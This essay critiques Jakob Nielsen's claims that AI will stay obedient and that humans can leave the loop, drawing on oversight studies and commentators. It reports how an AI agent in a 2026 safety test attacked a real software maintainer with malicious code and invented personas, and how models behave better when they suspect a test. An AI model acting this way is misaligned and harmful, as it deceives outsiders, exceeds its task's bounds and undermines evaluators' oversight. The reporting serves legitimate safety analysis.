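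In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues found another reason for a machine to accept human control. A machine that is unsure what people want can learn something from their decision to switch it off. In a simple version, a plan is worth +1 if it is good for people and −1 if it is bad, and the machine is right with probability *p* when it thinks a plan is good. Acting without asking is worth 2*p* − 1 on average. If a human who errs with probability *e* can stop the plan, the average is *p* − *e*. Deferring is therefore better when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the human makes fewer mistakes than the machine.

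Nielsen can't rely on this argument, because he expects AI's judgment to be better than ours by 2030. The machine would then have to defer to a human even when it was confident, perhaps correctly, that the human was wrong. Developers may be able to train it to do so, but it wouldn't be deferring because it lacked animal drives.

### Nielsen's notes on DeepMind

Nielsen doesn't mention instrumental convergence in his control argument, although he had written about it eleven days earlier in *From AGI to ASI*, a comic book with notes for designers. The book explains a Google DeepMind report of the same name by Tim Genewein and colleagues (2026). In the notes, Nielsen writes that the report highlights resource acquisition and self-preservation as goals on which AI systems may converge. He adds that researchers have made only partial progress on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let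 people correct it or switch it off.

He takes this seriously enough to advise designers to build brakes that let people pause and redirect an AI "without triggering an AI's self-preservation heuristics". He also advises UX researchers to check whether "highly persuasive, superintelligent systems" are manipulating users. This advice is hard to reconcile with his claims on 29 June that AI has no drive to persist and that persuasion will remain human. It could be a precaution against dangers he thinks unlikely, but he doesn't say so.

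Nielsen said less about danger in May, when he summarised an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom he calls one of the world's smartest people. The summary covers what AI still lacks, such as good memory and long-term reasoning, and Hassabis' estimate that AGI will arrive around 2030, but it doesn't mention risk. In the same newsletter, Nielsen reviewed Google's developer conference and complained about its new products. According to Axios' *AI+* (2026), Hassabis warned at the conference that society was running short of time to prepare for AGI. Nielsen left this warning out of his newsletter.

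### Designed or trained

The claim that engineers designed AI is true of the training program but misleading about the model it produces. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Developers then have it attempt tasks and reinforce the behaviour that scores well. They choose the text and the scoring, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Human writing is full of people who want to live and get their way, and a model can reproduce those patterns whether or not it feels anything. Scoring also resembles natural selection in that it preserves whatever works, including behaviour nobody intended.

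Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers the most developed defence of Nielsen's position. He argues that all values originate in a living thing's need to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive. A language model doesn't maintain itself. It produces text for people and takes its goals from their prompts, so it has no motive to preserve itself or compete for resources. Heylighen accepts that models absorb human values from their training text and finds this reassuring, because it helps them identify what matters to people.

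Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence. He argues that so many things interact in the real world that no possible computer could work out the consequences of every action, so a machine that relentlessly maximises one quantity can't exist. This is a good argument against a perfect maximiser. But people save money without calculating every future use for it, and a machine could likewise learn that more access or more time usually helps. It also matters little that the goal comes from a user's prompt, since the coffee robot got its goal from a customer.

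### Obedience to whom

Even a perfectly obedient AI could do great harm on behalf of a malicious person. Nielsen's argument addresses whether humans or machines will be in charge, but leaves open which humans. Tyrants have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, the East German security forces let about 70,000 protesters march past them. Machines that do whatever they are told would remove the protection that comes from people being able to refuse.

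Nielsen could answer that this is a problem for police and courts, and that humans would still be in control. But rather than leave this to the courts, AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. They have therefore already decided that AI should not always do what it is told, and it is harder to make AI obey selectively than to make it always obey.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

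In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI counted 19 actions, across ten runs, in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

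In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the volunteer in charge to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. Its instructions also didn't tell it to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had assumed that a model with safety training wouldn't need to be told. In some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, but the model also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. Mythos 5 therefore did literally what it was told, which was to try to solve the exercise. AISI (2026) defines alignment more strictly, as acting the way people intend.

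The incident gives little support to fears of AI wanting to rule. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at the task, and no agent tried to break out of its isolated environment or attack the institute's own systems. The behaviour does look like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since Mythos 5 collected false identities and tried to recruit other agents because they might help it finish the task.

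### An order and a list of facts

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident at AISI in a simulation without internet access. They took the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran the simulation 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four were usually enough for it to answer that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person.

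They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's notes, and the attacks continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This is better evidence for Nielsen than the incident itself, because facts about harm had not stopped the attacks in any run. A prohibition from the user might have worked better than one in the notes. But 12% is a high failure rate for a direct order, and people can only forbid actions they have thought of.

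In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, the model treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many ordinary programmers keep such files. Every error of this kind favoured continuing. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they lack the training data to confirm this. Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents, along with a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

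To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
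| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

LeCun would predict the fall in the rate from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 if engineers saw a fault and corrected it. But Anthropic's newer models also suspect much more often that they are being tested, and they may behave better for that reason. OpenAI's rates rose with each new model. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model reasoned that the results it was seeing were fabricated. GPT-5.5's rate of zero does not prove that it was obedient, since the reasons it gave for stopping were mostly practical obstacles.

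Some tests have gone better. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, though it couldn't rule out that they had recognised the test.

None of the eight models in the hacking exercises evolved, so by Nielsen's reasoning they should all be equally obedient. Yet Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs and Opus 5, from the same company, in 1%. Differences in training, or in how readily a model recognises a test, are more likely to explain this gap than anything the models share. The researchers had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the rates don't describe the products that companies sell. The rates also can't show whether any model would seek power. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's biased reasoning probably served only to complete its task, though they find this difficult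 to analyse.

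## Oversight, regulation and Nielsen's place among AI commentators

Tests like the ones on Mythos 5 measure how often an AI goes wrong, but people still have to decide what rate is acceptable. Nielsen proposed a rule for this in *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* (2023). For a given task and measure of quality, the rule compares the AI's score with the average score of the people who usually do the work. If the AI scores higher, it passes what he calls the Nielsen Test, and he argues that people should start using it quickly. He reasons that most people never get the best doctor or driver, only the one available.

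### Cars and prescriptions

Nielsen's main example is the self-driving car. The insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had 0.08 injury claims per million miles, 93% fewer than the 1.09 for human drivers. Nielsen applied that percentage to road deaths and estimated that AI drivers would save almost 40,000 American lives and 1.25 million lives worldwide each year. By his estimate, AI drivers would still kill 3,006 Americans a year, and he was "perfectly willing" to see a headline reporting those deaths.

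The evidence was weaker than it looked. Of Waymo's 39 million miles, about 35 million were test drives with a trained specialist behind the wheel. The cars drove only 3.8 million miles alone. They had no injury claims over that distance, while human drivers would have had about four. But Waymo's later record supports him. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. In October 2026 Nielsen reported that Waymo was getting 25% safer every year, which halves the risk about every two and a half years. He considered this slow for AI but fast for cars. That month he also reported that AI's errors on accounting tasks were halving every five months.

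In January 2026 Nielsen covered AI that renews drug prescriptions. Utah allows this for nearly 200 common medicines, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Renewals suit the Nielsen Test well because they are numerous and doctors can review a sample afterwards. A fair comparison also counts the patients who run out of pills while waiting for a human. But an average doesn't show how errors cluster, which matters because a software fault could affect everyone who takes the same drug, while a careless doctor endangers her own patients.

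### Disasters too rare to average

Nielsen writes that what matters is "the average outcome, not the outliers". This is reasonable when bad outcomes are common enough to show up in the average, but even road deaths were too rare to measure with the data he had. The United States has about 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused about half a death over Waymo's 39 million miles. Nielsen acknowledges that the result for injuries might not carry over to deaths.

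There are no past cases of human extinction from which to calculate an average risk. Nielsen says he "can't disprove" that AI will kill everyone, except by noting that it hasn't happened or come close. But people could say the same right up to the day of a catastrophe, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence about machines far more capable than today's.

A complete average would include every possible outcome, weighted by its probability. Suppose fast AI development saved 1.25 million lives a year but carried a small annual chance of killing all eight billion people. Expected deaths would exceed the lives saved if that chance were above about 1 in 6,400. People could live with such a risk for a thousand years and most likely see nothing go wrong, so no trial would reveal it. To assess the risk, they have to argue about how a catastrophe might happen. Nielsen does this when he adds that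 AI has no evolutionary drive to eliminate its competitors. His case on extinction depends on that claim rather than on the Nielsen Test.

His figures for road deaths also support a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. He uses them to argue for "full speed ahead" on AI in general, but a government could approve driverless taxis quickly and still be slow to allow superintelligence.

### The case against the human in the loop

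In 2023 Nielsen wanted people to check and edit what AI produced. But in *When Humans Add Negative Value* (2025), he wrote that the "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves an AI's work, "must die or be drastically reduced". By contrast, technology leaders usually promise a worried public that such people will always be there, according to Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025).

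Nielsen's evidence comes from experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The accuracy figures below include results from the study of doctors that he also cites to support AI diagnosis in poor countries.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

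The hotel and bird figures come from a review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT. Human-AI teams usually did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better partner alone. When people were better than the AI, working together tended to help. When the AI was better, people made the results worse by overruling its right answers and accepting its wrong ones. Showing them how confident the AI was, or why it had chosen an answer, didn't solve the problem.

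One of his other examples is wrong. Nielsen says that ZackS, a team without strong players, beat a grandmaster and his computer in 2005 by always playing the move its own chess program recommended. But according to Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, the team was two amateurs who ran three computers at once and won because they were skilled at directing them to examine particular positions deeply. Human judgment therefore still added a lot in 2005, though it adds little now that the best programs are rated about 700 points above the best human, who would be expected to score less than 2% against them.

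In November 2026, Nielsen announced the "death" of synergy between humans and AI and wrote that AI alone is often best. He makes an exception for creative work, where AI supplies ideas and people choose among them. He would also keep humans in safety-critical systems for as long as they can catch the machine's errors, such as when an autopilot struggles in unusual weather.

A more recent experiment gives him some support. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 doctors classified heart sounds with help from an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, the doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%, and only 12.5% of them mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. Asking doctors to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer, a common suggestion, didn't help. In the last round,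 those doctors scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The doctors prevented many errors, although Neely concludes that a person who can't see an error is no safeguard. When the AI worked well, the doctors were about nine points less accurate than the AI alone, and when it was always wrong, they were 58 points more accurate. On those figures, keeping the doctor raises average accuracy only if the AI is completely broken more than about 13% of the time. This supports Nielsen's view for a well-tested system, if a missed heart defect during a breakdown is no worse than one on an ordinary day.

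Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that human oversight works badly but want to repair it. They argue that developers give overseers almost no way to check an agent's work, and that long use of AI erodes the skills needed to check it. They want developers to give overseers' needs the same weight as the agent's capabilities. Nielsen disputes some of the evidence, writing in September 2026 that most research on the loss of skills studies the wrong condition. A few days later he wrote that asking users to watch AI carefully was "doomed to failure". Psychological research supports him on this. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals, as radar operators do, began to miss more of them within half an hour.

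### Setting goals and checking work

Nielsen dismisses the idea of a human checking the AI's work but still says that humans are in charge, because he separates agency from judgment. In his view, a person decides which video to make, for example, and the AI decides how to make it.

This works for a video, because its maker can watch the result, but less well when the result doesn't show how the AI achieved it. Someone who checked only whether Mythos 5 had solved its hacking exercise would have missed its attack on an outsider. In November 2026 Nielsen himself reported that people set goals for AI agents, but the agents heavily influence how the work gets done.

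Nielsen's practical advice leaves people with more control than his slogan suggests. He wants designers to decide in advance when an AI must hand over to a person, so that safety doesn't depend on someone noticing trouble. He says users must be able to halt an AI, and for long tasks he prefers a map of its main decisions to a full transcript. In practice, people would inspect and interrupt the work without approving every step. That is sensible for frequent, reversible mistakes, but somebody has to stop an agent before it deletes a company's only records.

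In the 2025 article Nielsen also writes that making AI's values match ours will be "critical when humans step back completely". This is hard to reconcile with his later claim that AI will simply do what it is told, since AI's values would matter much less if it obeyed automatically.

Nielsen expects some humans to stay in the loop mainly for show. Regulators may want a person to approve loans or job applications, and that person may take the blame for failures that nobody in the job could have prevented. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that the law already often determines whether a person stays in a system, and often does so badly. They warn against adding a human simply because people are better than machines at some things, since the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight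 of high-risk systems, and it tells overseers to beware of relying on the machine too readily, which the doctors in the heart-sound study would have found difficult.

### Cookie banners and AI law

Nielsen's clearest views on regulation concern the cookie consent banners on European websites. In December 2024 he cited an estimate that they waste 575 million hours a year in the EU, or nearly an hour and a half for each internet user. In June 2025, writing on UX Tigers, he called them "performative privacy", a show of concern that does little to protect anyone.

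Many privacy campaigners also want to get rid of cookie banners. In September 2026 a coalition of 19 organisations, academics and businesses asked the EU to abolish them, according to New Vision's *Kill the cookie banner, digital rights groups urge EU* (2026). But the campaign's website, *Kill the Cookie Banner!*, blames the tracking industry. European law forbids tracking people without their consent, so companies designed banners to get them to agree. The campaigners say that up to 90% of visitors click yes, although only about 3% want tracking.

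They want people to choose once in their browser and every website to be bound by that choice. The European Commission proposed this in 2025, but several member states oppose it. Browsers offered a similar setting called Do Not Track more than a decade ago, and it failed because most websites ignored it. Nielsen's complaint about the current rule is fair, because the rule is badly designed, but the best replacement is a law that requires websites to follow the browser setting.

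His other remarks are brief. In 2023 he blamed fear of self-driving cars, and the wish to regulate them heavily, on people's tendency to judge danger by the examples they remember. In August 2024 he wrote the headline "Europe too slow for AI". His September 2025 article on transformative AI summarises other people's proposals for legal safeguards for AI agents. In these pieces he takes no position on laws for the most advanced models, such as compulsory safety tests or licences, and his hatred of cookie banners doesn't show whether he would support such laws.

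### The accessibility dispute

Nielsen made his strongest case for replacing rules with technology in *Accessibility Has Failed* (2024). He wrote that 30 years of work to make computers usable for disabled people had been a "miserable failure". Few companies can afford to test their products with people who have every kind of disability, so they work through a checklist or do nothing. He thought blind people fared worst, because screen readers turn a page designed to be seen into a long stream of speech. He expected that in perhaps five years AI would generate a new interface for each user, and a blind person would get one designed for listening.

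The proposal infuriated accessibility specialists. Roselli (2024), in *Jakob Has Jumped the Shark*, called it a paradox, because the AI would have to learn accessible design from the same industry that Nielsen said had failed. It would also have to detect each user's disability. Roselli added that Nielsen seemed to have included no disabled people in his research, a strange omission for someone who built his career on testing with users.

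In *Jakob Nielsen's problematic claims about accessibility*, Hidde de Vries quotes Léonie Watson, a blind specialist, who replied that generative AI "barely understands accessibility". May, in *We need to talk about Jakob*, feared that executives would use the article as an excuse to postpone work that disabled people need now. In *“AI” won't solve accessibility*, Eric Eggert considered the idea dangerous because people without disabilities often impose technical solutions on disabled people. Some critics still liked the idea of a personal interface, including one quoted by Roselli who was disappointed that Nielsen had dismissed so much progress.

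Nielsen was right that the results were poor. In 2024 the nonprofit WebAIM checked a million popular home pages and found that 95.9% broke the standard accessibility guidelines, down from 97.8% five years earlier. But most of the faults were simple, such as faint text and missing image descriptions, and companies can fix them cheaply. Many companies had never seriously tried to follow the guidelines, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the guidelines work. May's fear also had a precedent in 2025, when the US Federal Trade Commission made accessiBe pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website comply with the guidelines.

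AI has since become much more useful to blind people. In November 2025 Nielsen reported that it helped them but that AI products still had accessibility problems. By September 2026 he was writing that AI agents helped blind users at least as well as screen readers and might already do better. The comparison is uncertain because the results came from separate studies. Agents that operate an existing website also differ from the individual interfaces he predicted, and many rely on the labels that developers write for screen readers. Google is working on something closer to his prediction. *How AI tools can redefine universal design to increase accessibility* (Croak and Sepah, 2026) describes interfaces that Google developed with disabled people and that adapt to each user's needs.

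### What ordinary people post about AI

Nielsen often contrasts gloomy media coverage with the way ordinary people use AI. In June 2026 he described a study in which Stanford professor Andy Hall analysed 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos about AI. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered hostile ones by about three to one. Among the hostile videos, 22% were about AI taking over creative work, 19% about deepfakes and misinformation, 13% about lost jobs, and only 8% about existential risk. Many of the videos about existential risk were clips of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. If a quarter of all the videos were hostile, about 2% of the total were about existential risk.

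This is useful information about public opinion, although people who post videos aren't typical. It has no bearing on whether the risk is real, and Nielsen doesn't claim that it does. His own hopes were hardly more popular. Scientific breakthroughs made up 1% of the favourable videos, while 43% were memes and visual effects, such as dancing pandas.

### Optimists and pessimists

Among well-known optimists, Nielsen most resembles the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen argued that AI is a tool with no evolved urge to survive, and that people who expect it to destroy jobs assume that the amount of work is fixed. Nielsen endorsed the essay, with a reservation about its headline, and wrote about Andreessen again in February 2026. Both have also argued that slowing AI would cause deaths. Andreessen did so in October 2023, and the following month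 Nielsen published an estimate of how many people would die on the roads because of slow deployment. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI, so he has more to gain than Nielsen from light regulation.

Yann LeCun, who makes almost the same case as Nielsen about control, doubts that language models alone can reach human-level intelligence. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training gives AI goals nobody chose, and that a superintelligence would kill everyone in pursuing them.

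| | Date of superintelligence | Human control | Jobs | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | Around 2030 | People keep it because AI has no drives | No lasting mass unemployment | Dislikes cookie banners; no stated position on advanced models |
| Andreessen | None in his 2023 essay | People keep it because AI is a tool | More jobs at higher wages | Few new rules; existing laws against misuse |
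| LeCun | Not with language models alone | Engineers can build in safeguards | No mass unemployment | Regulate products, not research |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No date, possibly soon | Impossible with present methods | Minor beside extinction | A worldwide halt, with controls on AI chips |

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the Nielsen Test for superintelligence. Engineers usually make machines safe by learning from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. LeCun trusts engineers to correct faults early. Nielsen shares LeCun's confidence, but on Nielsen's timetable engineers would have much less time to make those corrections.

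Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose growth rates Nielsen borrowed for that timetable, is much more worried. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner called control of systems far smarter than people an unsolved technical problem. He thought researchers could solve it, but that things could easily go wrong if AI began to improve itself rapidly. He feared that self-improving AI could make a decade of progress in a year or less, which would leave researchers about that long to learn how to control it. He also expected the US government to take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028. Nielsen wrote about a possible centralised American AI project in July 2025.
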